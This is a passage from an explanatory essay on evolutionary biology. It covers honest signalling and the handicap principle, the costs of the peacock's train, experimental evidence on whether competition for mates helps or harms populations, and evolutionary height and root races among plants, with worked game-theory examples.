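Grafen concluded that signals of quality are honest, that they are costly, and that they cost low-quality males more. He thought this vindicated Zahavi, and wrote that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap". Many biologists agreed, and the handicap principle, once widely mocked, became the standard explanation of honest signals.

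Penn and Számadó accept Grafen's mathematics but reject his conclusion. In their reading, the model supports the 1977 letter and not the handicap principle, because nothing in it rewards waste. Each male grows his ornament only as large as benefits him, and selection favours large ornaments in spite of the harm they do him. Weak males stay honest because an *additional* unit of ornament harms them more than it harms strong males. The argument doesn't depend on how much honest males' ornaments harm them in total.

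Economists already had a nearly identical model. In the 1970s, Michael Spence asked how employers can judge applicants whose ability they can't observe. If studying is harder for less able people, a degree can show that someone is able even if they learned nothing useful while earning it. Spence called this signalling, and he never claimed that able people must find studying hard for their degrees to show their ability.

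Some signals are honest for other reasons. The calls of toads and stags indicate body size, and biologists generally assume that a small animal's anatomy prevents it from faking a large one's call. Magnus Enquist showed in a 1985 model of fights that two signals can distinguish strong animals from weak ones even if neither signal costs anything to make. A weak animal that signaled strength would sometimes scare off another weak one, but it would also end up fighting strong opponents, and if those fights are harmful enough, it does better by signaling honestly.

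### A signal that costs the honest nothing

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) built a game in which the cost that honest signallers pay and the cost that deters cheats vary separately. Each sender is either good or poor, and only the sender knows which. The sender chooses a strong or weak signal, and a receiver who sees it decides whether to give the sender a prize worth 1,200 Hungarian forints. Every sender wants the prize, but the receiver gains only by giving it to good senders and refusing poor ones.

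The table shows what senders earn in five of the nine versions of the game if receivers reward the strong signal and refuse the weak one.

| Version of the game | Good sender, strong signal | Good sender, weak signal | Poor sender, strong signal | Poor sender, weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal is free for good senders, costs poor ones 1,500 | 1,200 | 200 | −300 | 0 |
| Strong signal costs good senders 100, poor ones 1,500 | 1,100 | 100 | −300 | 0 |
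| Strong signal earns good senders 100, costs poor ones 1,500 | 1,300 | 300 | −300 | 0 |
| Either signal costs good senders 100, poor ones nothing | 1,100 | −100 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Strong signal leaves either type 1,500 worse off than the weak one | 1,200 | 1,500 | −300 | 0 |

In the top row, a good sender pays nothing for the strong signal and does best to use it. A poor sender who used it would have to pay 1,500 forints and would lose 300 overall even after winning the prize, so he sends the weak signal. This potential cost keeps the signal honest even though nobody ends up paying it.

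Honesty here depends on what each type gives up by switching from the weak signal to the strong one. In the first row, good senders give up 200 forints, which is less than the prize, and poor senders give up 1,500, which is more. The next two rows keep these differences and change only what good senders pay. The signal stays honest whether it costs them 100 forints or earns them 100. In the fourth row, good senders pay for their signal, but poor senders can cheat for free and gain 1,200 forints, so receivers learn nothing. In the bottom row, both types would give up more than the prize is worth, so neither uses the strong signal.

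The researchers then had 196 students in Budapest play the game in groups of 12, 16 or 20, with 20 rounds of each version. When switching from the weak signal to the strong one cost poor senders much more than good senders, 71% of signals were honest. This fell to 56% when switching cost both types the same, and 49% when the two signals cost the same. The amount good senders paid made no significant difference: 59% of signals were honest when signalling earned them money, 57% when it was free and 60% when it cost them something.

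These results are limited evidence about ornaments for two reasons. Even in the favourable versions, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and only about 65% of good senders were using the strong signal by the last rounds. The test was also a little unfair to Zahavi. The researchers took the handicap principle to predict honesty in the fourth row of the table, where cheating is free, but he had written that a reliable signal must cost a cheat more than an honest animal. The result does refute the claim that cost by itself makes a signal honest, which is how people usually state the principle.

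The same separation holds in a much more general model. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, consider a signaller who asks for an amount z of something a receiver controls, such as food from a parent. For a signaller of a given quality, the receiver does best to give the amount ẑ. Let B(z) be the signaller's benefit from receiving z, and let T(z) be everything else that signalling does to its fitness. Signalling is honest if the signaller's total fitness, B + T, is highest when it asks for exactly ẑ. Near ẑ, this requires

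T(z) = D − B′·(z − ẑ) − (½B″ + ε)·(z − ẑ)²

where B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit at ẑ, and ε is any positive number. Adding B to T cancels the terms in B′ and B″, which leaves

B + T = B(ẑ) + D − ε·(z − ẑ)²

Asking for more or less than ẑ lowers the signaller's fitness by ε times the square of the difference. D is the effect of signalling on an honest signaller's fitness. Changing D moves the whole fitness curve up or down without moving its peak, so an honest signal can be costly (D below zero), free or beneficial. When survival and mating success are multiplied, as in Grafen's model, D also appears in the other terms, but honest signals can still be free or beneficial.

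Grafen's signals were costly because he also assumed that a stronger signal always costs more, and that the lowest-quality males send no signal and bear no cost. Together these assumptions rule out a free signal for any other male. They may well be true of some ornaments, in which case honest males of those species do bear a cost. The general model shows that an honest signal need not be costly, but not that any real ornament is free. It also doesn't show that animals will arrive at an honest state, since partly dishonest states can be stable too.

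### Efficient for each male, wasteful for all of them

Számadó and Penn both conclude that signals should be efficient and not wasteful, meaning that the resources a male puts into an ornament serve his own reproduction. A race can still be wasteful if every male puts in a sensible amount but all would do better if all put in less.

Fromhage and Henshaw (2022) argue in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* that because a male must both survive and mate, selection favours putting roughly equal resources into each, and that this alone makes ornaments honest. Suppose a male's success is the amount he puts into survival multiplied by the amount he puts into his ornament. A male with 10 units does best with five in each, which gives 25, while seven and three gives only 21. A male with six units does best with three in each. The better male therefore has the bigger ornament, without having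 to handicap himself to prove his quality.

Now suppose every male halves his ornament and puts the difference into survival. The better male then has 2.5 units of ornament and 7.5 of survival, and the poorer male has 1.5 and 4.5. If the number of matings is fixed, each male gets the same share as before, females can still tell the two apart, and both males have 50% more to put into staying alive. But either male would win more matings by returning to an even split, so the restraint would not last. An ornament can therefore be wasteful even if it signals efficiently. This conclusion depends on ornaments actually taking resources away from survival, and I have simply assumed here that they do so unit for unit.

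In the balance model, better males have both larger ornaments and more resources left over for survival, so the most ornamented males may live longest. Penn and Számadó report that ornament size and survival are often positively correlated. This does not mean that ornaments are free, just as rich people's large houses do not mean that houses are free. To measure the cost, researchers have to change the ornament, or compare the same males with and without it.

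### The peacock's train

Zahavi used the peacock as an example. He thought a male's long plumes made it harder for him to move about and escape predators, and bright ones made him easier to see. Researchers have since studied all three effects.

Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016), in *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, measured how much energy peacocks use to walk. They put the birds on a treadmill inside a box and calculated energy use from the oxygen the birds consumed and the carbon dioxide they gave off. They tested ten males in May, with full trains 1.5 metres long, and nine in November, when the new trains did not yet extend beyond the body. The data at each speed came from five to eight birds.

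The birds used less energy in May, with the full train, than in November. At 0.75 metres per second, the fitted curves give about 21 watts above the resting rate in May and 23 in November, a saving of 12%. Their strides were the same in both months.

Thavarajah and colleagues suggest that the birds' bodies change with the season, perhaps because testosterone builds up muscle before breeding. They do not claim that carrying feathers saves energy, which would be odd. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the train from that of the season. If a peacock in May would use even less energy walking without his train, the train has a cost that the comparison hides, and any extra muscle may have a cost too. The result does show that a peacock in breeding condition doesn't struggle to walk, though Zahavi expected him to.

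In 2014 Graham Askew of the University of Leeds avoided the problem of season by filming five male peacocks taking off before and after he cropped their trains to imitate the moult, according to the news site ZME Science. He used high-speed cameras to reconstruct each flight in three dimensions. The train weighs over half a pound on average, as the magazine Audubon reported, and flight is a peacock's main defence against predators, but the train's drag had a trivial effect on take-off.

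Each bird served as its own comparison, which makes this the cleaner of the two designs. A study of five birds can still miss a small effect, which might matter to a male escaping a predator. Askew also measured only the first moments of flight. In the University of Leeds' *Peacock's train is not such a drag* (2014), he cautions that the feathers might impair running or make flight less stable, and says that males spend about 3% of their daily energy growing the train.

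That 3% is the clearest cost anyone has put a number on, but neither experiment tested how it affects the birds or measured the effort of display, in which the male raises his train and vibrates it long enough to hold a female's attention. Energy is also only a stand-in for fitness. A male may lose almost nothing if he can make up the 3% by feeding a little longer, but the same 3% might kill him in a bad year.

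Predation bears on survival more directly. Kane, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers*, searched the literature and found no evidence that males with full trains run a higher risk than other peafowl. Leopards, tigers and dholes (wild dogs of Asia) all take fewer peafowl than expected from the birds' numbers. In one feral population, the adult males that predators killed tended to have relatively small trains. In another, adult males were half as likely as females to be killed by predators. Only three males were killed there, and they had trains about 5% longer than the survivors'.

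These records are sparse, and they have the weakness expected from the balance model. Males with small trains may be weak and easy to catch for reasons unrelated to their feathers. Females may be at higher risk because they sit on eggs on the ground. Nobody in these studies altered males' trains and then counted the deaths.

Kane and colleagues also asked whether predators notice the colours. Cats and dogs have only two types of colour receptor, while most birds have four, and cats and dogs do not tell red from green. Using photographs of feathers and a model train of 28 eyespot feathers set against foliage, the researchers estimated that most of the feathers they studied stand out to other birds about as well as ripe fruit does. They also estimated that the train's contrast in colour and brightness is too low for a mammal with two receptor types to detect. They did not test live predators,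 and their estimates leave out the movement and noise of a displaying male, which a leopard may notice.

Even the train's benefit is uncertain. Several studies found that males with more elaborate trains mate more often, but a seven-year study found that neither train length nor the number of eyespots was linked to how often males mated. Singh and Jagadeeshan (2025), in *A long tail of truth and beauty*, think that males also use the train to establish dominance over one another, and that biologists may have exaggerated its harm, since males shed it after the breeding season. They worked from museum specimens and measured no costs, so their claim about harm is conjecture.

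This evidence does not show that the peacock's train is harmless. Ornaments can be dangerous, as in guppies, where researchers have found evidence that predatory fish select against the showier males. In peacocks, the harms that seemed obvious to Zahavi have turned out to be small or undetectable wherever researchers have tested for them. The likeliest remaining harms come from growing and displaying the train, and nobody has measured how much these reduce survival. A conspicuous trait is therefore not evidence of waste until someone has measured the harm it does. For the peacock, that would mean shortening the trains of some males, leaving others alone, and comparing the two groups' survival and number of young over several years.

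## Whether competition for mates harms the population

Bull elk fight each other for cows, and larger antlers help a bull win. The economist Robert Frank (not the Frank of Frank and Slatkin's equation) uses them as an example of a wasteful race. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win the same fights and the cows would still find mates. But no bull would have to grow so much bone or run from wolves while carrying it. Frank draws a lesson about markets from the example, and it depends on a chain of claims about elk:

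1. Cows determine how many calves there are, so a bull can father more only if other bulls father fewer.
2. Relative antler size decides fights, so shrinking all antlers in proportion leaves the winners the same.
3. Large antlers make a bull less likely to survive.
4. Every bull would therefore do better if all antlers were smaller.
5. The elk population would therefore do better too.

The first four claims, which describe a wasteful race among bulls, are plausible, though the peacock's train shows that the harm to survival needs measuring. The claim about the population doesn't follow from them. If large antlers kill some bulls but the rest can mate with every cow, the number of calves stays the same, and the cows have fewer rivals for food. Kokko agrees with the gist of Frank's argument but thinks the net effect on the population is a question for experiment and observation.

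### Harm to females and the removal of bad genes

Competition among males can lower the number of young if it harms females. *Precopulatory but not postcopulatory male reproductive traits diverge* (Wensing, Koppik and Fricke, 2017) reviews the well-studied case of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. A male passes more than 130 proteins to the female along with his sperm. Some of them make her lay eggs and make her less likely to mate again. This protects his paternity, because the last male to mate fathers about 80% of a female's young in one laboratory population. But the proteins can shorten her life and reduce the number of young she has. Biologists call such a clash between male and female interests *sexual conflict*.

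In other species, males harass females, kill young, eat food that females need, or put resources into weapons instead of caring for their offspring. Sexual conflict can also occur within the genome, when genes that make sons successful make daughters less fertile.

Competition among males can also benefit the population by removing harmful mutations, which arise in every generation. If a male needs to be in good all-round condition to win matings, males that carry many harmful mutations tend to lose.

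Suppose a population has 100 males and 100 females, 20 of each sex carry one copy of a harmful mutation, and every female has ten young. If carrier males win half as many matings as other males, they father 11% of the 1,000 young instead of 20%. Half of those young inherit the mutation, so the share of all young who get it from their father falls from 10% to 5.6%, while the population still has 1,000 young. For the same reduction through mothers, carrier females would have to raise half as many young as other females, and the population would have only 900 young.

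The two effects can occur in the same species, and we can't work out from theory alone which is larger. In the bulb mite, some males are fighters with a weapon and others are unarmed scramblers. Łukasiewicz, Niśkiewicz and Radwan (2020), in *Sexually selected male weapon is associated with lower inbreeding load*, mated brothers with sisters for four generations, which exposes harmful mutations that normally stay hidden. Females from lines founded by fighters lost less fitness than females from lines founded by scramblers, so the fighters probably carried fewer such mutations. Without inbreeding, however, females from fighter lines were less fit, as we would expect if the genes for weapons harm daughters.

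### Fruit flies without rivals

Researchers can measure the net effect of competition for mates by removing it. In *Experimental removal of sexual selection reverses intersexual antagonistic coevolution*, Holland and Rice (1999) kept four lines of fruit flies for 47 generations. In two lines, each female lived with a single male chosen at random, so males had no rivals and females had no choice. In the other two, each female lived with three males. Lifelong monogamy should favour gentler males, because a male who harms his only mate has fewer young.

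By the end, males from the monogamous lines harmed females less, and females from those lines had lost some of their resistance to harmful males. Holland reports in *Sexual selection fails to promote adaptation to a new environment* (2002) that the monogamous lines also had a net reproductive rate about 30% higher. This rate is a reasonable measure of population fitness because it reflects both the number of surviving offspring and how fast they develop.

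Critics suggested that the monogamous lines had evolved smaller males, which might do less harm, or that they were more inbred because fewer males fathered each generation. Rice and Holland (2005) tested both ideas in *Experimentally enforced monogamy*. They estimated that the lines were about equally exposed to inbreeding, with effective population sizes of 200 and 239. Inbreeding would also have lowered the monogamous lines' output, but their output was higher.

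The flies' weights did not differ significantly between the two treatments, and weight predicted only one of the seven effects that Holland and Rice had reported, the net reproductive rate, which matters most for the population. Rice and Holland attributed this link to chance, since seven tests have a 30% probability of producing at least one false link. They may be right, but two lines per treatment are too few to show how much of the gain in output came from ending sexual conflict.

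Wensing and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with ten monogamous lines and ten in which three males lived with three females. After more than 70 generations, they had males compete against a standard rival. Males from the group-living lines won 55% of the matings, and males from the monogamous lines won 39%. But females from the two kinds of line had about the same number of young, both after about 50 generations and after 79. Females survived for about 20 days with either kind of male.

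A third design produced the opposite result to Holland and Rice's. In *Female responses to experimental removal of sexual selection components in Drosophila melanogaster*, Innocenti, Flis and Morrow (2014) removed the males from some lines after an hour, so that each female mated only once. Females in those lines evolved to lay fewer eggs, and they recovered part of the loss after 25 generations in which they could mate repeatedly again. Removing the males also reduced crowding, so the number of matings was not the only difference between treatments.

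There is better evidence that competition makes male flies more manipulative. *Sexual conflict drives male manipulation of female postmating responses in Drosophila melanogaster* (2019) describes more than 150 generations of enforced monogamy, during which males repeatedly evolved to manipulate females less and their genes for seminal proteins became less active. This supports Holland and Rice's explanation, but it doesn't show that the population has more young as a result.

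Removing harmful genes ought to help most when a population faces a new environment to which many of its genes are poorly suited. Holland tested this by keeping flies in mild heat stress for 36 generations, either in pairs or with four males to each female. The adapted flies' net reproductive rate was six standard deviations higher than that of unadapted flies in the same heat, but the lines with competing males adapted no faster than the pairs. Males from the two groups also did not differ in how much they harmed females, perhaps because the sexes spent only a short time together in each generation.

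### Flour beetles with five males to a female

Experiments on the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* give better support to the idea that competition removes harmful mutations. Researchers kept some lines in which five males competed for each female and others in which beetles bred in single pairs, and matched the theoretical effective population sizes. In a study published in 2015, Lumley and colleagues then mated brothers with sisters from these lines, generation after generation. Every family from lines with weak or no sexual selection had died out after ten generations, while some families from lines with strong sexual selection were still alive after 20.

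In *Lineages evolved under stronger sexual selection show superior ability to invade*, Godwin, Spurgin and colleagues (2018) tested beetles from the same regimes against competitors after 77 generations. They put ten males from one line into a population of 50 females and 40 males of another strain with a mutation that swells the antennae. Over the next eight generations, they counted the beetles with normal antennae. By the fifth generation, 79% of beetles had normal antennae if the invaders came from lines with competing males, and 44% if they came from single-pair lines. By the eighth, the figures were 94% and 78%.

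Godwin and colleagues treat invasion as a test of a population's overall fitness, but it measures relative fitness. When they kept pairs apart from competitors, both kinds of invader had about 76 young per pair. The swollen-antennae strain had 96 and still lost the contest, so the winners were not the most productive, as in the long-term experiment with bacteria.

However, males winning mates did not fully explain the invaders' success, because Godwin and colleagues could reproduce the observed spread in simulations only if the invaders' offspring also survived better. Better survival might well help a whole population that is short of food, but the experiment did not compare how large the two kinds of line would grow on their own.

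How much competition for mates helps a population seems to depend on how many harmful mutations there are to remove, and on whether ordinary natural selection is already removing them. *Courtship Song Does Not Increase the Rate of Adaptation* (2014) lists four sets of tests on 21 harmful mutations in fruit flies. Sexual selection removed 10 of them. In bulb mites, sexual selection improved fitness after researchers added mutations with radiation, but the benefit disappeared when they let differences in survival and fertility affect which mites reproduced.

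### What 65 experiments show together

Cally, Stuart-Fox and Holman (2019), in *Meta-analytic evidence that sexual selection improves population fitness*, combined 459 effects from 65 studies in which researchers strengthened, weakened or removed sexual selection on males. They expressed each effect in standard deviations to compare traits as different as lifespan and egg number. A positive effect means animals did better with sexual selection.

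| Type of measure | Examples | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Directly related to population fitness | Female reproductive success, share of offspring that are viable, extinction rate | 0.13 |
| Indirectly related | Lifespan, male mating success, sperm quality | 0.24 |
| Relation unclear | Body size, male reproductive success | 0.21 |
| Immunity alone | Resistance to infection | −0.42 |

The overall average effect was 0.24. An effect of 0.13 is small, meaning an average animal from a population with sexual selection would do better than about 55% of animals from a population without it. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.13 effect runs from 0.02 to 0.24 in one statistical analysis and includes zero in another. Immunity clearly suffered, perhaps because sex hormones that help males compete also weaken their immune defences.

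The individual effects also varied widely around the average. Cally and colleagues found that about 95% of this variation came from real differences between the effects, not sampling error. Small studies reported large benefits more often than chance would explain, which suggests that small studies without such a benefit were less likely to be published. If so, the true averages are lower than the published ones, and the published effect on direct measures is already only slightly above zero.

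Kokko also objects to the measures of male fitness. If 100 females have 1,000 young, the males father 1,000 young between them, however well they compete. If the number of males stays the same, their average reproductive success can change only if the females' output changes. Yet Cally and colleagues found that stressful conditions increased the benefit of sexual selection for females and reduced it for males. Kokko concludes that the male measures must be proxies, such as success against a rival, that reveal little about the population. Cally and colleagues had already excluded male mating success and male reproductive success from their direct measures, so the objection weakens the overall average of 0.24 more than the figure of 0.13.

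Kokko concludes that the question is still open. The experiments are evidence against a general claim that competition for mates harms populations, at least in the laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence that competition benefits populations.

### Extinction outside the laboratory

In 2018, Martins and colleagues published a study of fossil ostracods, tiny crustaceans with hinged shells. In the group they studied, males and females have differently shaped shells because males need room for large reproductive organs, so the difference between the sexes indicates how much males invested in reproduction. Species with the largest male investment had an estimated extinction rate ten times that of species with the smallest.

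This is the most direct evidence on extinction, because the species actually died out. It is still a correlation, and species whose males invest heavily may differ from others in ways that can't be seen in the shells.

Studies of living species have to use the risk of extinction instead. Hasegawa and Arai (2017), in *Sexually dimorphic swallows have higher extinction risk*, compared 72 species of swallows and martins. Five were threatened, and in four of those the males and females had different plumage. After allowing for shared ancestry, body size and migration, they estimated that the odds of being threatened were 18 times higher for species in which the sexes differ. Because so few species were threatened, the estimate is very rough, with a confidence interval from about 2 to more than 130.

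Hasegawa and Arai suggest that long tails make swallows less able to cope with the storms, cold and drought that cut off their supply of flying insects. In 2003, Morrow and Pitcher found no such link across birds in general, but they found that species with larger testes, a sign of competition between males' sperm, were more often threatened. The link with plumage may therefore be limited to birds that live like swallows.

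Bro-Jørgensen reported in 2014 that among bovids, the family that includes cattle, sheep and antelopes, species with large horns are at greater risk of extinction. But hunters prize large horns, so some of the risk may come from hunting rather than from the burden of carrying them.

The Irish elk, a giant deer whose antlers could span more than three metres, is the popular example of a species killed by its own ornaments. Stephen Jay Gould weakened that story in 1974 by showing that its antlers were about as large as expected for a deer of its size. In 1999, Moen and colleagues revived a milder version, calculating that bulls took minerals from their skeletons to grow antlers and had to replace those minerals by grazing, which became harder when the climate cooled and the vegetation changed. But researchers have since dated bones from Siberia to about 7,700 years ago, long after that cold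 period, so the cooling alone can't have caused the extinction.

Even if large antlers did starve some bulls, the females had no antlers and could go on calving as long as enough bulls remained.

### How the laboratory and the fossils could both be right

The experiments compare populations that have competition for mates with populations that have little or none. Males of every swallow and ostracod species compete to some extent, so studies of swallows and of the ostracod fossil record compare species that invest a little in competing with species that invest a lot. A moderate amount of competition might remove harmful mutations while an extreme amount endangers the species.

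Laboratory animals also have little chance to evolve burdensome ornaments. Most of the 65 studies used insects or other small invertebrates, whose males compete largely by courting, scrambling for females and producing sperm. Anything like a swallow's tail or an elk's antlers would hardly have time to evolve in a few dozen generations, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much such traits harm the animals that carry them.

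The kind of hardship matters too. The experiments usually used an unfamiliar food, a slightly higher temperature or extra mutations as the source of stress. Animals can adapt to these over generations, and competition among males may speed this up, although it did not in Holland's heat experiment. A storm kills within days, before a population can adapt, and swallows can't shorten their tails in time because feathers change little between moults. Hasegawa and Arai draw the same distinction from models by Martínez-Ruiz and Knell, in which sexual selection can raise or lower the risk of extinction, depending partly on how the environment varies and whether males in poor condition grow smaller ornaments.

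Suppose an island has room for 1,000 birds of each of two species, one long-tailed and one short-tailed. Competition among males has removed so many harmful mutations from the long-tailed species that its females can raise 5% more young. Since the island is full, both species stay at 1,000 birds. Every few centuries, a storm kills 99% of the short-tailed birds and 99.9% of the long-tailed ones. The short-tailed species has ten survivors and may recover, but the long-tailed species has only one and dies out. A laboratory experiment lasting 50 generations would detect only the 5% advantage, and the extinction would appear in the fossil record.

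These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that rare disasters explain the pattern in ostracods. The example shows only that a trait can improve reproduction in ordinary years and still make extinction more likely.

Neither kind of evidence quite tests Frank's thought experiment, in which the bulls keep fighting but with smaller antlers. Enforced monogamy ends the fights, which removes any waste but also stops competition from sorting the males. So a population could do better with competition for mates than without it, and could do better still if the antlers were smaller.

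The closest test used the broad-horned flour beetle, whose males fight with enlarged mandibles. In *Natural selection increases female fitness* (2021), Okada, Katsuki and colleagues exposed males in some populations to predators. The mandibles in those populations evolved to be smaller, and the females' fitness rose. The most likely reason is that genes for large mandibles in sons make daughters less fertile. If so, the population gains when the mandibles shrink, as Frank's last claim requires, but it gains because females become more fertile, not because males are relieved of the burden of large mandibles.

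## Height races in forests and crops

A hectare of forest receives the same sunlight whether its trees are three metres tall or thirty. A tree that is taller than its neighbours gets a larger share because its leaves shade theirs. If the neighbours grow to the same height, every tree is back to its old share but has a longer trunk to build and keep alive. Trunks are much like the antlers in Frank's thought experiment, but breeders have actually shortened the stems of wheat and rice.

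Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, liken the race to an audience in which the front rows stand up. Everyone behind them has to stand too, and in the end nobody sees the stage any better. The phrase "tragedy of the commons" comes from a story about herders who each add cattle to a shared pasture until overgrazing destroys it. Competing plants don't destroy the light, but they lose the material they put into stems instead of seeds.

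Rankin and colleagues consider a plant that shades out another, takes all the light and produces as many seeds as the two would have produced together. Winning is wasteful only if the plant had to grow extra stem to do it.

*Differences in Light Interception in Grass Monocultures Predict Short-Term Competitive Outcomes* describes an experiment in which researchers surrounded single grass plants with neighbours of their own or another species. Red fescue and sweet vernal grass grew far less among the taller Yorkshire fog and meadow foxtail than among their own species, and the two taller grasses grew far more among the shorter ones than among their own.

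Height can also protect a plant from fire and grazing animals. Lindh, Falster and colleagues (2018), in *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution*, think this protection could explain heights of up to about 10 metres, but most forests are much taller. Competition for light is the most plausible reason for trunks taller than about 10 metres.

### The height at which the race stops

*On strategies of plant behaviour* (Morris, Lundberg and Brown, 2016) starts with the rule that the best height for a tree is the height of its neighbours plus whatever it needs to get out of their shade. If height had no drawbacks, trees that followed this rule would grow without limit. But a taller trunk takes more upkeep, and the tree has to move water further. At some height, the light a tree gains by overtopping its neighbours no longer outweighs these drawbacks.

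Givnish modeled this in 1982 for plants growing at a given density. A plant taller than the rest produces more per gram of leaf because its leaves get more light, but it also needs more stem, so leaves make up a smaller share of its weight. When all the plants are at the stable height, a taller or shorter plant would not produce more than the others.

Suppose that standing one centimetre above the neighbours raises production per gram of leaf by 2%. In a stand 50 centimetres tall, an extra centimetre reduces the leaves' share of the plant's mass by 1%, so taller plants do better and spread. At 100 centimetres it reduces the share by 2%, which cancels the gain, and the race stops. At 150 centimetres the reduction would be 3%, so shorter plants would do better. If the plants stood further apart, the extra centimetre might raise production by only 1%, and the race would stop at 50 centimetres.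 Givnish's model likewise predicts taller plants where the leaf cover is denser, and his data on forest herbs supported the prediction.

The height at which the plants stop need not be the height at which the stand grows best. If the loss per centimetre rises evenly with height in the example, a 100-centimetre plant has 37% of the leaf share of a plant with almost no stem, and a 50-centimetre plant has 78%. If all the plants in the 100-centimetre stand had stopped at 50 centimetres, each would have about twice the leaf share, and the same light would fall on them.

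Later work extended the argument to trees. In *Optimal plant defence under competition for light and nutrients*, de Vries, Evers and colleagues (2020) cite a 1990 paper by King among the studies showing that competition pushes plants to invest more above ground than is best for the population. In *Plant height and evolutionary games*, Falster and Westoby (2003) conclude that arms races explain the vertical structure of the world's vegetation, which is inefficient for growth. The models they discuss predict taller vegetation where there is more leaf area per square metre of ground.

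Some models have no single stopping height. Lindh and colleagues report that Iwasa, Cohen and Leon found a stable mixture of tall and short trees when crowns were thin enough. In a model where each plant competes only with its neighbors, no height was stable, because shorter plants could invade a stand that had reached the supposed stopping height.

### A contest for a fixed amount of light

To see how many seeds a race like this can waste, suppose two plants compete for light worth 100 seeds. Each plant's share of the light equals its share of their combined effort, and a plant makes one fewer seed for each unit of effort. If neither made any effort, they would split the light and make 50 seeds each.

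That truce wouldn't last, because a plant that spent 1 while the other spent nothing would take all the light. Against a rival that spends 1, a plant does best to spend 9, which wins it 90 and leaves a net gain of 81. The best reply to 9 is 21, and the best reply to 21 is about 25. The best reply to 25 is 25, so the race stops there. Each plant gets half the light and nets 25, and either would net slightly less if it alone switched to 20 or 30.

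The same reasoning works for any number of plants. A plant that spends v against N − 1 rivals that each spend u nets

100·v / (v + (N − 1)·u) − v

One more unit of effort brings in 100·(N − 1)·u / (v + (N − 1)·u)² seeds and uses up one. In the stable outcome, these two amounts are equal and all the plants spend the same, so each spends 100·(N − 1)/N² and nets 100/N² seeds. Morris and colleagues use a more general version of this formula, in which the amount the plants compete for can change with their effort.

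| Number of plants | Each spends | Each nets | Each would net if none spent anything | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90 |

As the number of rivals rises, each plant's effort falls but the total effort rises. An observer who measured a single plant would see its effort fall from 25 to 9 and might conclude that the race had eased, when it was using up 90% of the light's value.

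The race also reduces how many plants the light can support. If a plant needs a net gain of 1 unit of energy to replace itself, light that provides 100 units could support 100 plants that put nothing into stems. The same light supports only 10 plants that race, because each of them uses 9 of the 10 units it captures to grow its stem.

### Unequal shares and safe light

Higher leaves get light first, so a slightly taller plant may take a much larger share than its neighbor. The contest model instead divides light in proportion to effort. This is roughly how roots divide nutrients, since a root of a large plant takes up no more than a root of the same size on a small one.

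Morris and colleagues represent this by raising each plant's effort to a power α, greater than 1, before working out the shares. In the contest, this multiplies what each plant spends by α. If α is 1.5, two rivals each spend 37.5 and net 12.5. Ten rivals would each spend 13.5 to win 10, so they can't all survive, and at most three could break even. This fits Morris and colleagues' model, in which strong competition for light leads to a few large trees that put most of their resources into stems and leaves.

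Other features of real plants limit the race. *Competitive optimization models, attempting to understand the diversity of life* (Farrior, 2014) models a plant's seed output as the light it captures minus the resources it uses to grow tall. If neighbours compete for all their light, taller plants invade a short stand, become common and lose their advantage, and then still taller plants invade, until the plants produce no seeds. But part of a real plant's light reaches it whatever its neighbours do. If half its light reaches it regardless, the race stops when seed output has fallen to half the maximum.

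The result is similar in the ten-plant contest. Suppose each plant has light worth 5 that no rival can take, and all ten compete for the remaining 50. Each then spends 4.5 and nets 5.5, compared with 10 if none raced.

Farrior names two more restraints. Extra light or water is worth less to a plant that already has plenty, so that plant gains less by taking more from its neighbours. And if a resource is abundant for part of the year, a plant gains nothing by competing for it during that time.

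How extra carbon dioxide affects the race for light depends on which restraint is at work. Van Loon and colleagues modelled soybean plants, which compete partly by growing more leaves. The model correctly predicted that the plants would grow more leaf area when researchers gave them extra carbon dioxide. In the model, safe light was the main restraint, and extra carbon dioxide makes the contested light more valuable, so the race goes further. Farrior argues that if the main restraint had been the diminishing value of extra light, the plants should have evolved to grow fewer leaves instead.

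### Too many roots

Plants also compete below ground, where growing more roots can increase the total amount of nutrients harvested. A new root takes up some nutrients that no plant would otherwise have reached and some that a neighbour's roots would have taken. The plant benefits equally from both, so it grows more roots than would be best for the group. Gersani and colleagues modelled this in 2001, and Morris and colleagues extend their model.

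Suppose plants with r units of root between them take up 20√r units of nutrients, and growing each unit of root uses one unit of nutrients. The table shows the stable outcome in the same patch of soil.

| Number of plants | Total roots | Total nutrients taken up | Total left after paying for roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 225 | 300 | 75 |
| 10 | 361 | 380 | 19 |

Two plants competing for nutrients lose a quarter of what they could have had between them, whereas two plants competing for a fixed amount of light lose half. The extra roots bring in extra nutrients, though not enough to make up for the resources used to grow them. With ten plants, the difference nearly disappears, because most of what a plant's new root takes up would have gone to a neighbour. Farrior (2015) describes the same effect where water is scarce. The amount of fine root that makes each plant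 most competitive can slow the growth of all of them.

A plant can't put the same material into both roots and stems, so the two races compete for resources. De Vries and colleagues simulated populations of 100 plants, each with its own inherited way of dividing its growth among roots, stem, leaves and chemical defences against insects. Plants that made more seeds contributed more to the next generation. After 75 generations, plants grown at 16 per square metre were taller and had smaller roots than those grown at one per square metre.

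Crowding that increased competition for light but not for nitrogen also led to weaker defences. A height race may therefore leave plants with less protection against insects as well as fewer resources for seeds. The simulation doesn't show how large this effect is in nature, because de Vries and colleagues had no good measurements of how much protection a given amount of defence provides.

### Crowns in simulated forests

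Lindh and colleagues simulated the evolution of crown shape to test whether evolution leads to productive trees. In their model, trees grow from seedlings, shade themselves and each other, and die if they produce too little. Disturbances such as storms and fires clear patches of forest, where new seedlings grow. Two inherited traits could evolve: how close to the top of the tree the leaves sit, and how wide the crown is relative to its height.

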